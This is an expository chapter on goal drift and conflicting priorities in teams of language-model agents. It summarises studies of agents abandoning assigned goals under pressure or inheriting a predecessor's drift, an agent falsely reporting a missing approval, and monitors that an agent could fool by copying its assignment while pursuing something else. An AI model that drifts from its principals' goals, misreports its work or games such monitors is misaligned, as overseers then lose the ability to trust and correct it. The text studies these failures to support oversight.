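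*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) dates drift from the first step at which an agent takes on an unauthorised role or objective, or starts to act on unsupported evidence. Preparatory steps don't count unless they themselves change what the agent is doing. Writing code that can limit a release to a few customers would not count as drift, but telling the cost watcher that the manager had approved a trial would. The paper also distinguishes an agent that replaces its goal from one that pursues a hidden side task alongside it. The second is probably harder to notice, since the original work still gets done.

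All these tests involve inferring why an agent acted. Siu and colleagues describe the information an ideal checker would need, such as which input led to an action, but acknowledge that perfect checkers may not exist.

### Drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment firm. A language model managed the firm's portfolio, and its system prompt told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented three months, it received new information and could buy and sell stocks. For 30 steps, it received news articles and emails favouring the opposite goal, though none contained a direct instruction to switch.

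The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal under pressure than in a run without pressure. If the share invested in line with the goal falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. The most effective messages appealed to the agents' helpfulness, for example by pointing out that higher profits would help pension funds.

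In a second experiment, the agents had to pursue profit until the fund met a set condition, then return to their main goal of reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some with 64 steps of profit-seeking first. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Across the models, agents were worse at selling the polluting stocks they already held than at buying the right new ones. A builder that moves from a trial to a full release might similarly start the new work but leave the trial's shortcuts in the code.

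To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the trading history with a meaningless message of the same length. Most drift scores fell substantially, so distance from the original instruction is not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies and actions with random text, drift increased with the number of these random replies. The agents seemed to be continuing whatever pattern of behaviour their context contained. Arike and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

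### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

If agents continue the patterns in their context, one agent's drift could spread to its successor. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. On their own, all the models kept to the profit goal through 30 steps of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations.

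Menon and colleagues then had the models continue, for ten steps, from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal. The system prompt still stated the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude typically recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

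The models did worse when GPT-4o-mini's record included 32 steps of pursuing a temporary goal. In that case, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. The others usually invested new money correctly but kept stocks they should have sold.

The effect depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered fully after taking over. Their assigned goal was to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, and they were under pressure to treat the sickest first. A drift score measures departure from the instruction rather than harm, and many people would prefer an agent that gave in to that pressure.

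The main takeover test used a single GPT-4o-mini record, with ten runs per model. Every task offered a clear choice between two goals. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results do not show how models of late 2026 would behave.

The result matters for handovers because teams often replace an agent mid-task. Suppose the release team's builder is a cheap model that gets stuck on Wednesday, and the harness replaces it with a stronger one. If the first builder had begun to skip checks to meet the deadline, its record would contain many examples of this. The stronger model might follow those examples even if it had passed every test of resistance to pressure when tested alone.

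Passing on less of the record has drawbacks too. *Handoff Debt* (2026) is named for the extra work a successor must do when it receives too little information. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that stronger coding models did better when they received less of a weaker model's record, while weaker models did worse without a stronger model's record. These results concern the quality and cost of the work, not drift, but they suggest that a team should not pass on the full record automatically.

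A handover could instead separate what the first agent did from why it did it. *Do Not Restart* (2026) proposes a method for preserving completed work. If the first agent has already paid an invoice, its successor should send the receipt without paying again. But the method preserves earlier commitments without reconsidering whether they are desirable, so it could also preserve the results of drift. The successor should therefore receive the current goal directly from its source, along with a list of completed actions, and check that the unfinished work still serves that goal.

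Summaries can distort a goal even if no agent is under pressure to change it. *EAIR* (2026) tested newer models in simulated company work, where information passed through several agents. At the first handoff, 137 of 146 summaries dropped the manager's expression of uncertainty, but at most 3.3% of summaries at any handoff changed the scope. A message such as "we can probably ship on Friday if the review is done" could become "we will ship on Friday". In one run, an agent noticed that an approval was missing and later sent a message claiming that the team had it. In 60 of the 96 runs with signs of such drift, the error was caught before it reached the customer. The experiment concerns distorted information, so it doesn't show whether newer models inherit another agent's goal.

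### Comparing teammates' plans

A team can detect some divergence without knowing which agent is right. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) studied failures among simulated helicopter pilots. In one mission, three pilots flew to a meeting point, where two attackers were supposed to land while a scout flew ahead. One attacker kept flying with the scout because its sensor had failed. None of the pilots noticed, but a person watching the screen could easily see something was wrong.

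In Kaminka and Tambe's method, a pilot watches its teammates and lists the plans that could explain what each is doing. It then checks whether the whole team could be following the same plan. But the same behaviour can fit more than one plan. For example, the scout flies forward whether or not it has reached the meeting point, so an attacker watching it cannot tell which plan it is following.

A pilot could interpret ambiguous behaviour charitably, by choosing the explanation under which the team agrees most. It would then never raise a false alarm, because if everyone were following the same plan, that explanation would be among those it considers, and it would choose that one or another in which everyone agrees. But it could miss a real disagreement. A suspicious pilot, which chooses the explanation with the most disagreement, would catch every real disagreement but also raise false alarms.

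Kaminka and Tambe tried these rules in all eight combinations of pilots seeing or missing the meeting point. In six of them, the pilots were following different plans.

| Monitor and rule | Disagreements detected, out of 6 | False alarms, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, charitable | 4 | 0 |
| Attacker, suspicious | 6 | 2 |
| Scout, charitable | 6 | 0 |

An attacker that used both rules could be certain in the four cases where the rules agreed, and would have to ask its teammates in the other four. Kaminka and Tambe prove that a single monitor cannot do better with a fixed rule based only on how much the team seems to agree, because the same observations can arise whether or not the team agrees, and a fixed rule gives the same answer in either case.

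The scout did better because the attackers' behaviour was easier to interpret. They fly under one plan and land under the other. Kaminka and Tambe call an agent whose behaviour visibly differs between two plans a key agent. If every pair of plans has a key agent, and all members watch the key agents and interpret them charitably, at least one member will notice whenever a disagreement arises, and nobody will raise a false alarm. The proof assumes that each monitor's list of explanations always includes the teammate's actual plan and that the team does not split into groups with separate plans.

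Suppose the release team must choose between releasing on Friday and holding until Monday. The reviewer scans code under either plan, but the builder deploys the update only under the Friday plan. If the builder misses a decision to hold, the reviewer can see it preparing to deploy and raise the alarm, but if the reviewer misses the decision, the builder may not notice. A designer could fix this by having the reviewer lock the release whenever the plan is to hold, so that the builder can check for the lock.

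The assumption about the list of explanations is harder to satisfy with language models. The pilots chose from a fixed library of plans, whereas a language model may follow a plan that nobody thought to list. The method also detects only disagreement, so it would miss a team that agrees on the wrong goal. It would also miss the failure in which the scout never finds the enemy and all three pilots wait forever, because they still agree.

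Kaminka and Tambe also measured how long disagreements last. In simulated football matches of 6,000 time steps, they counted the steps from the moment one player switched plans until its group agreed again. For the goalkeeping group of their 1997 team, the average was 32.8 steps without messages and 5.8 with them. For the 1998 team, whose players could observe the game better, the averages were 13.3 and 3.7. The release team's developer could similarly use the logs to measure how long the last agent took to act on the new version after each change of goal.

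### Comparing stated goals

Language-model agents can also write down what they are trying to do, and software can compare this text with the assigned goal. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SEPM*, include such a comparison in a system that coordinates teams of agents. Let *g* be an agent's current goal, *a* its assigned goal and *t* the overall task with its constraints. The divergence between the agent's goal and its assignment is

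*D* = β[1 − sim(*g*, *a*)] + (1 − β)[1 − *J*(*g*, *a*; *t*)].

The function sim measures how similar the two texts are. It represents each text as 256 numbers, using a simple technique that mainly reflects which words the texts share. *J* is a score between 0 and 1 from the language model GPT-5-mini, which judges whether the agent's intended action is consistent with its assignment and the task. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.55, and the manager agent intervenes if *D* is above 0.35.

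They show why similarity is not enough with the example of finding a restaurant versus booking one. "Find a restaurant for Friday" and "book a restaurant for Friday" share four of their five words. Suppose their similarity is 0.8. The divergence based on similarity alone would then be 0.2, too low to raise an alarm. But an agent that was only supposed to find a restaurant would commit the user to one if it booked a table. If the judge gives a consistency score of 0.1, then *D* = 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52, and the manager agent intervenes. "Review the payments update" and "release the payments update" are just as easy to confuse.

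With these settings, a difference in wording alone can also cause a false alarm. "Hold until Monday" and "postpone the launch by three days" could mean the same thing on a Friday. If their similarity were 0.3, *D* would be at least 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385, even if the judge considered them perfectly consistent. A lower β would avoid this but make the system depend more on the judge.

A more basic problem is that the formula compares texts, but an agent's working goal shows in its choices. When Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goals at the end of the simulations, the answers largely matched the measured drift. But several of Menon and colleagues' models recognised the right goal and still failed to pursue it. Such an agent could copy out its assignment and get a divergence of zero despite not pursuing the assigned goal.

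Liu and colleagues also compare each agent's plan with the one it was assigned, counting the steps and dependencies that differ, and check for conflicting reports about the state of the task. The system ranks records from the environment as the most reliable source and an agent's own inferences as the least.

Adding the three checks to the rest of the system raised scores from 45.3 to 54.7 on a test of office work, from 34.0 to 38.3 on web tasks, and from 86.6 to 89.6 on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Liu and colleagues ran each condition only once, and these figures do not separate the effect of comparing goals from the effects of the other two checks.

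### Who may change the goal, and how everyone learns of it

A check can mislead if it uses an outdated version of the goal. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) describe a shared repository they used for their own work at Microsoft Research. Their agents consulted the goal files first, but these files often stayed the same while people developed their ideas in meetings. The repository also contained 186 meeting transcripts, and it was hard to know which of this material an agent was using. An agent could therefore follow the written goal faithfully after the team's goal had changed.

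Lindley and colleagues describe teamwork as a cycle. A team builds enough understanding to work together. As its members act, they change the situation and their interpretations drift apart, and they then rebuild enough understanding for the next step. "Drift" is broader here than in the experiments because it includes any difference in interpretation, and some differences are useful. For example, a reviewer that interprets "safely" more strictly than the builder may be doing its job well. Differences become a problem when they lead to incompatible actions.

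The study also draws on two other teams. Members of a machine-learning research group believed they shared an objective but had subtly different priorities, which they often discovered only at the next meeting. A scientific team had an agent ask its members structured questions before starting an analysis, and three people gave three different answers to one question.

These accounts show how goals become outdated in real work, but not how often. The study of the scientific team focused on four people, the other team study had seven participants, and the third case was the researchers' own project. The researchers used AI to help analyse the two team studies and have not yet tested their framework on new cases. The people in these teams could sort out misunderstandings in conversation, which the release agents may not have the chance to do.

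Combined with the experiments, the study suggests a procedure for changing the release team's goal:

1. The manager, or someone the manager has named, approves the change. Agents may propose revisions, and may refine the goal without asking as long as they leave it intact.
2. The harness gives the new goal a version number and marks the old one as superseded. It accepts a proposed change only if the version it was based on is still current. Liu and colleagues use this rule for their system's stored procedures. If the builder drafts a change to version 3 while the manager publishes version 4, the harness rejects the draft.
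3. The harness puts the new version into every agent's context before the agent's next action, in the manager's own words, so that a summary cannot remove a condition.
4. Each agent replies with the version number and says what it will do differently, including what it will undo. The harness refuses to release the update for an agent that has not done this.

The instructions should specify who may revise the goal. When Menon and colleagues gave models a system prompt with one goal and a user message with the opposite goal, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Following the user counts as drift only if the user has no authority to revise the goal.

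Agents also need to be told explicitly when the goal changes. In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, perhaps because their context was full of actions that served it. Asking an agent what it will undo addresses the other common failure, in which the agent pursues the new goal but leaves the old goal's results in place.

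This procedure covers changes that come from the manager. If an agent learns on its own that the goal has ended, it still has a duty to tell the others.

### How often to check

Checking takes time and uses up context, but the longer a team waits between checks, the more work it may waste. In a simple model of this trade-off, each check uses *K* units of resources, and the team checks every *n* steps. At each step there is a small probability *h* that an agent starts to diverge from the current goal. Each step after that wastes *c* units until the next check, which always detects and corrects the problem.

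Checking costs *K*/*n* per step. If *hn* is small, the probability that an agent starts to diverge between two checks is about *hn*. On average it starts halfway through the interval, so the team loses about *n*/2 steps at a cost of *c* each. The expected loss per interval is *hn* × *cn*/2, which is *hcn*/2 per step. The total cost per step is therefore about

*C*(*n*) = *K*/*n* + *hcn*/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The cost is lowest where the derivative, −*K*/*n*² + *hc*/2, is zero, which gives

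*n* = √(2*K*/(*hc*)).

With *K* = 5, *h* = 0.01 and *c* = 10, the best interval is √(10/0.1) = 10 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, per step | Divergence, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The numbers are invented, but the table shows that the interval does not have to be exact. Checking twice or half as often as the ideal raises the total cost by only a quarter. Because of the square root, overestimating *h* by a factor of four only halves the interval.

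The assumption that *h* is constant is doubtful. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs by how closely the agents followed a standard sequence of tool calls. The difference was small at first and grew steadily, which suggests that each departure from the sequence makes the next more likely. If the release team's *h* rose to 0.04 by Thursday, the best interval would fall from 10 steps to 5.

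Checks also miss some divergences. If each check detects an existing divergence with probability *d*, independently of the others, the divergence lasts an average of *n*(1/*d* − 1/2) steps instead of *n*/2, and the best interval becomes √(*K*/(*hc*(1/*d* − 1/2))). When *d* is 0.5, the best interval is about 6 steps. If the checks always miss the same kind of drift, that drift would last longer than this average, because repeating the checks would not help.

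Finally, every step of divergent work does the same damage in the model. In practice, writing code for the wrong version of the goal wastes a little time, but releasing it to every customer could lose money that the company cannot recover. Lindley and colleagues recommend rebuilding a shared understanding before actions that are hard to reverse and when responsibility passes to someone else. The release team should therefore check the goal immediately before the release and at every handover, even if it ran a scheduled check one step earlier.

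## When agents with one goal have different priorities

Suppose the release team checks its goal on Thursday, and all three agents have the current version, which is to release the update to every customer by Friday, safely and within the budget. The builder wants to skip a slow security check, the reviewer wants to run it twice, and the cost watcher would rather not pay for it at all. They share the goal but rank time, safety and cost differently.

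An agent's contextual priority is the order or weight it gives to competing considerations because of its role, information, principal or situation. Two agents with the same goal can differ for several reasons:

- **Information:** the reviewer has read about attacks on a similar payment system, and the builder has not.
- **Role or situation:** the reviewer's instructions put safety first, while the builder's put the deadline first. Each might adopt the other's ranking in the other's position.
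- **Principal:** the builder acts for the product manager and the reviewer for the head of security, and these two people want different things.

A developer can try to find out why two agents rank priorities differently by changing one condition at a time. If the builder agent reads the reviewer agent's files and then ranks safety first, as the reviewer does, the agents differed because they had different information. If the agents swap rankings when the developer swaps their role instructions, the roles explain the difference. If the difference remains after both changes, the agents' principals probably disagree.

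Different priorities are often useful. A reviewer that puts safety first will search for flaws longer than a builder with a deadline would, and the team benefits if the builder learns of the flaws in time to fix them. If all three agents ranked everything the same way, they would probably overlook the same problems. Different priorities defeat the common goal when agents undo each other's work, or when one agent sacrifices something the goal requires to follow its own ranking. To tell whether a difference is harmful, the developer has to look at the combined effect of the agents' actions, not at how similar their rankings are.

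### What agents can settle by exchanging information

Two agents have a common prior if they assigned the same probabilities before either learned anything privately. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two such agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and their current estimates of some event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) takes this theorem as a starting point.

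For example, suppose the release will lose customer data only if the new code has a fault and the backup is broken. The builder and the reviewer both start by treating the two problems as independent, each with a probability of 50%. The reviewer then learns that the code has a fault, and the builder learns that the backup is broken. Each now puts the risk of data loss at 50%, and they exchange these estimates. The builder reasons that the reviewer would have reported 0% if the code were sound, so the code must have a fault. The reviewer makes the same inference about the backup, and both raise their estimates to 100%. Their estimates were already the same before the exchange, but this was not common knowledge, so each learned something from the other's estimate.

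Without a common prior, agents can look at the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose the builder starts with a 1% probability that someone will attack the release, and the reviewer starts with 20%. Both then read a report that is four times as likely to appear if an attack is coming. The builder's estimate rises to about 4% and the reviewer's to 50%.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a common prior and considers *N* agents, some of them human, that have to agree on *M* objectives. Each objective *f*ⱼ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world, such as the share of customers whose payments go through. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree if, for every objective *j* and every pair of agents *i* and *k*,

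Pr(|Eᵢ[*f*ⱼ] − Eₖ[*f*ⱼ]| ≤ εⱼ) > 1 − δⱼ,

where Eᵢ[*f*ⱼ] is the value that agent *i* expects, given its own prior and what it has learned. If ε is 0.05, a builder that expects 93% of payments to go through agrees with a reviewer that expects 90%.

Nayebi's lower bound states that, in the worst case, any method of reaching agreement requires a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

*M* *N*² log(1/ε).

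The logarithm comes from a case in which each agent has a private number and the objective depends on the sum. Each bit an agent sends about its number halves the range of values it could have, so another agent needs about seven bits to estimate the sum to within 1/100. In his 2025 proof, Nayebi then multiplies by the number of pairs of agents and by the number of objectives. The factor *M* is reasonable, because the numbers for different objectives are unrelated. The factor *N*² is doubtful, because in the proof's own example one agent could collect a rounded number from each of the others and send back the total. That takes about 2*N* messages instead of an exchange between every pair, a difference that hardly matters for a team of three but would matter for a team of a hundred.

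The upper bound shows that ideal reasoners can always reach agreement. They need at most a number of messages proportional to

*M* *N*² *D* + *M*³ *N*⁷ / (ε²δ²),

where *D* is the number of possible states in the largest task. The agents first exchange messages until a common prior fits their beliefs, which accounts for the term with *D*. They then use that prior to bring their estimates together. The bound stays the same if the agents report only whether their estimate is high, medium or low compared with a reference value. Adding a fourth agent to a team of three multiplies the second term by about 7.5.

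The number of states is usually the larger problem. A release that depends on 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and one that depends on 40 has about a trillion. For methods in which agents first construct a common prior and each message changes their beliefs only gradually, Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows with *D*. Agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling have particular difficulty with rare events. If they differ only about something that happens in one release in 10,000, they may need around 10,000 samples to discover the difference.

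Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values in advance is intractable, and recommends using fewer objectives, delegating some of them, or revealing them gradually. The bounds only partly support this advice. Since the lower bound is proportional to *M*, agreeing on thirty values takes at least thirty times as much communication as agreeing on one, which software agents could manage. Agreement requires too much communication when the list of values grows exponentially or when the agents have to agree on what each value implies in every possible state. The manager of the release team would do better to give the agents a short list, such as no leaked card numbers, no lost payments and no spending above the limit, and have them compare their estimates in the situations where a mistake would be serious.

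### How far the agreement results apply to language models

The upper bound assumes that the agents are perfect Bayesian reasoners, have unlimited computing power, and report their estimates honestly. It also assumes that each agent knows what every other agent would have learned in each possible state. In the backup example, the builder could interpret "50%" only because it knew that the reviewer had checked the code. A harness could help by listing the files each agent has opened, but it couldn't list what each agent noticed in them.

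For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi derives an upper bound on the time needed that grows exponentially with *D*. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose tolerances, the bound is more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Because it is an upper bound, and applies to agents that must be hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners, it does not show that two language models would need nearly that long to settle a practical question.

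Agents in these models also volunteer their estimates and learn from everyone else's. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* tested whether language-model agents do anything similar. It covered more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, with agents such as Claude Code running Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. No agent could complete a task alone. Each worked in an isolated container with its own documents and permissions, acted for its own principal, and could reach the others only through messages.

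Lead agents often contacted no other agents, even though they had a directory of them. Whether they contacted anyone depended mainly on whether the task description mentioned that another agent had the missing documents. In one legal case, the lead reported that an expert's report had not been provided, when an agent it had never contacted had the file. A release team could fail in the same way if the builder assumed that its own files were all the evidence.

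Agents that did communicate accepted each other's claims too readily. The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although some agents repeated calculations. One agent, whose browser tool was disabled, said it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages another way. The rest of the team believed it and stopped trying. Agents ran checks only where the protocol required them. The researchers relied partly on automated labelling and tested each model mainly in its own harness, so they claim to show which failures occur, not how often a given model will fail in these ways.

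A more basic limit is that exchanging evidence may not settle differences in priorities. The builder and the reviewer could agree that releasing on Friday carries a 5% risk of an attack and that waiting would cost the company a day's sales, and still disagree about whether to release. Nayebi's framework can cover this by making "this is the best action" one of the objectives, but only if the agents already share a standard for what is best.

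### Priorities that change with the situation

Some priorities should change as the work proceeds. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) gives the example of a car that always has the same three objectives but ranks them differently depending on where it is. It should put speed first on a motorway, pedestrian safety first in a busy city, and avoiding uneven surfaces first in a construction zone.

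Their model, the contextual lexicographic Markov decision process, extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of planning in which each action leads from one state to another with a known probability and earns a reward. In the extended model, every state belongs to a context, and every context has its own strict order of objectives. The order is lexicographic, like a dictionary's, so the planner compares two plans on the most important objective and looks at the next one only if they tie. Some states, such as an uneven road in a city, fit several contexts, so the contexts are also ranked, and the highest-ranked one that fits applies.

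A strict order for each context can make a plan go round in circles. Suppose the release team's update can be in one of two states before release. In state A, the slow check is in place, and the deadline context applies, with time ranked above safety. In state B, someone has removed the check, and the security context applies, with safety ranked above time. The possible actions are:

| State | Action | Result | Time |
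|---|---|---|---|
| A: check in place | Run the check | Safe release | 10 hours |
| A: check in place | Remove the check | State B | 1 hour |
| B: check removed | Release without it | Unsafe release | 1 hour |
| B: check removed | Restore the check | State A | 1 hour |

If only the deadline mattered, the best plan would be to remove the check and release, which takes two hours. If safety always came first, the best plan would be to restore the check whenever it was missing and then run it. Either plan leads to a release. But in the release team, the builder acts in state A and the reviewer acts in state B. The builder keeps removing the check and the reviewer keeps restoring it, so the update is never released, even though each action is an improvement according to the priorities of the agent that takes it.

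Rustagi and colleagues avoid such cycles in four steps:

1. The planner works out the best policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere.
2. It combines these policies, taking the action for each state from the policy of that state's context.
3. It checks whether the goal can be reached from every state. To do this, it gives the goal a value of 1 and every other state a value of 0, then repeatedly updates each state's value from the states that its action leads to, reduced by a discount. A state that still has a value of 0 at the end cannot reach the goal.
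4. If it finds such a state, it recalculates the policy of the lowest-ranked context involved, while keeping the actions of higher-ranked contexts fixed. If this doesn't solve the problem, it includes the next context up and tries again.

In the release example, states A and B lead only to each other, so both have a value of 0. If the security context ranks higher, the planner keeps "restore the check" in state B and recalculates the action in state A. Removing the check would now only lead back to A, so the quickest way to a release is to run the check. This ends the cycle and, with a discount of 0.9, gives state A a value of 0.9 and state B a value of 0.81. The builder still puts time first, but it now takes the reviewer's response into account.

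The result depends on the ranking of the contexts. If the deadline context ranked higher, the planner would keep "remove the check" in state A. The reviewer could then end the cycle only by releasing without the check, and a reviewer that puts safety strictly first may prefer never to release. Rustagi and colleagues assume that a policy without such conflicts exists under the chosen ranking, and that one of the objectives is to reach the goal. A designer would have to rank that objective high enough for it to matter.

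A strict order can also be too rigid. An agent that ranks safety strictly above time would delay the release by a year for the smallest reduction in risk. Weighted objectives avoid this, but somebody has to choose the weights, and Rustagi and colleagues note that this often takes considerable tuning. A strict order seems best for requirements the manager would never trade away, such as keeping card numbers secret.

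The method also has a single planner that knows every state, context and order of priorities. In Rustagi's *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025), several agents plan their tasks separately. A monitor then calculates the harm their joint actions would cause and estimates each agent's contribution by simulating what would have happened if that agent had acted differently. The agents that contributed most then plan again. In simulations and tests with robots, this reduced the harm without changing every agent's plan. But Rustagi leaves to future work the release team's problem, in which agents in different contexts obstruct each other.

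A harness could still catch the cycle in a simpler way. If the log shows that one agent has removed the same check twice and another has restored it twice, the harness could block further changes to the check until someone decides which priority applies.

### When roles and instructions conflict

An agent may also give up the priorities of its role when a user or another agent presses it to. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies teams in which such a request conflicts with the agent's system prompt, which defines its role. The paper assumes that the system prompt should take precedence.

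One language model wrote a scoring guide for each task, and another used it to rate the agent's behaviour from 1 to 5 on whether it worked towards the goal, stayed in its role, kept within the knowledge it was supposed to have, and obeyed its constraints. The final score was the average of the four ratings. Scores fell when system and user instructions conflicted, although the tested models' general ability appeared intact.

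Wan and colleagues then compared how the models processed matching prompts with and without a conflict. Attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of a text to each other, differed most in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the differences peaked around layers 18 to 22. Training only these layers to favour the higher-scoring responses raised the accuracy of a team built with AutoGen, a framework for agent teams, by 5.6 percentage points on a set of medical questions.

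Accuracy on medical questions is only indirect evidence that agents follow their roles, and the models were small ones from 2024. The average can also hide a serious failure, since an agent that scores 5 on three questions and 1 on obeying its constraints still gets a 4. For the release team, the more important limitation is that both agents in the cycle could get full marks. The builder is following its instruction to protect the deadline and the reviewer its instruction to protect customers, so better role-following would make the cycle more stable.

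Giving a role a priority also does little if the agent has no power to act on it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes a release scenario in which a security agent found a malicious software package and sent a message to block the release. The release engineer had authority over the release, and nothing in the message system stopped it from shipping the code anyway. If the manager wants the reviewer's priority to prevail in such cases, the harness should block the release until the reviewer withdraws its objection. If the reviewer's concern is only one of several considerations, the harness should pass it on without giving the reviewer a veto.

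### One agent with several principals

The two remaining questions are how much weight each principal should get and whether that weight should ever change. Better planning alone cannot answer them, because they concern what people want. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) look for Pareto-optimal policies for a single agent that acts for several principals. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off, with each principal judging by its own beliefs.

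If the principals have the same beliefs, a theorem by John Harsanyi implies that the agent should give each principal a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell show that this rule no longer works when the principals expect different things to happen.

In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. But if it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy in advance, although one of them will end up with nothing. A robot that looked at the cake and then applied fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's preferences could not follow this policy. It would always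 split the cake if the weights were roughly equal, and otherwise always give the whole cake to the same person.

The general result is that the agent should multiply each principal's weight by the probability that this principal had given to what the agent has since observed. For two principals with initial weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, who gave an event the probabilities *P*₁ and *P*₂, the new weight of the first is

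*w*₁*P*₁ / (*w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂).

Suppose the product manager and the head of security share one release agent and start with equal weights. The product manager puts the probability that a supplier will deliver a repair by Wednesday at 0.8, and the head of security puts it at 0.2. The repair arrives on time. The product manager's new weight is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and the head of security's is 0.2. If the repair had not arrived on time, the weights would have been reversed.

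The new weights can change what the agent does. Suppose that, compared with waiting, the product manager values a Friday release at +10 and the head of security at −20. With equal weights the total is −5, so the agent should wait. With the new weights the total is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it should release. Before Wednesday, both principals had reason to accept this arrangement because each expected an average weight of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, though they could not both be right.

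This shift means the head of security loses influence over the release because of a mistaken forecast about a supplier, even if customers' card numbers are as vulnerable as before. If the same thing happened again with the same forecasts, the head of security's weight would fall to about 0.06. A principal who had considered an event impossible would lose all influence if it happened. Pareto-optimality only rules out policies that every principal could agree to improve. It doesn't make the result fair, or protect customers who are not among the principals.

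Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and the agent's policy, and still disagree after taking each other's views into account. They note that the principals must be willing to honour the arrangement after the implicit bets have been settled. In a company, the person who lost influence might withdraw the agent's permissions. The result therefore gives principals a reason to agree in advance on how their weights will respond to events, but it does not permit agents to change the weights on their own.

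### Several agents with several principals

When each principal has its own agent, a bad outcome may come from disloyal agents or from loyal ones that work together badly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) models this as a game that agents play on behalf of their principals. It separates alignment, how closely the players' preferences match, from capabilities, which determine how well the agents achieve what they prefer. It measures the result by the principals' welfare regret, the difference between the best total value they could have received and what they got.

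Suppose a product manager and a finance manager each have an agent, and the possible outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Product manager | Finance manager | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller release within the budget | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Full release over the budget | 8 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Postponed release | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| The agents block each other | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Two perfectly loyal agents could still block each other if they coordinate badly, in which case the developer should improve their communication. If both agents prefer less work, they could instead coordinate flawlessly on postponing the release, and the developer should then improve their goals. Fixing only one of these problems would not guarantee a good result.

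Even loyal and capable agents may give their principals the wrong weights. If the agents count the product manager's gains twice, the full release scores 17 and the smaller one 15, so they choose the full release, with a regret of 1. Calibration is the framework's term for getting these weights right. The framework also measures how much the principals' wishes conflict. If each manager could have a favourite outcome, the total would be 8 + 7 = 15, but the best available outcome gives only 10, leaving a gap of 5 that better agents cannot close.

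*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure conflict in groups that can include both people and AI agents. It divides the agents' concerns into problem areas, such as deadlines or spending, and assumes that each agent has at most one goal in each area. Misalignment in an area is the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals there.

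For example, suppose the builder and the cost watcher aim to release on Friday, while the reviewer aims to wait until no finding is open. Two of the three pairs conflict, so misalignment is 2/3. If the goals are only 50% likely to prove incompatible, because the reviewer may finish in time, misalignment falls to 1/3. The measure can also account for how much priority each agent gives an issue, by multiplying each pair's conflict by the geometric mean of their weights (the square root of the product). If the reviewer's weight for the deadline is 0.25 and the others' is 1, each conflicting pair counts half as much. The overall score is the average across problem areas.

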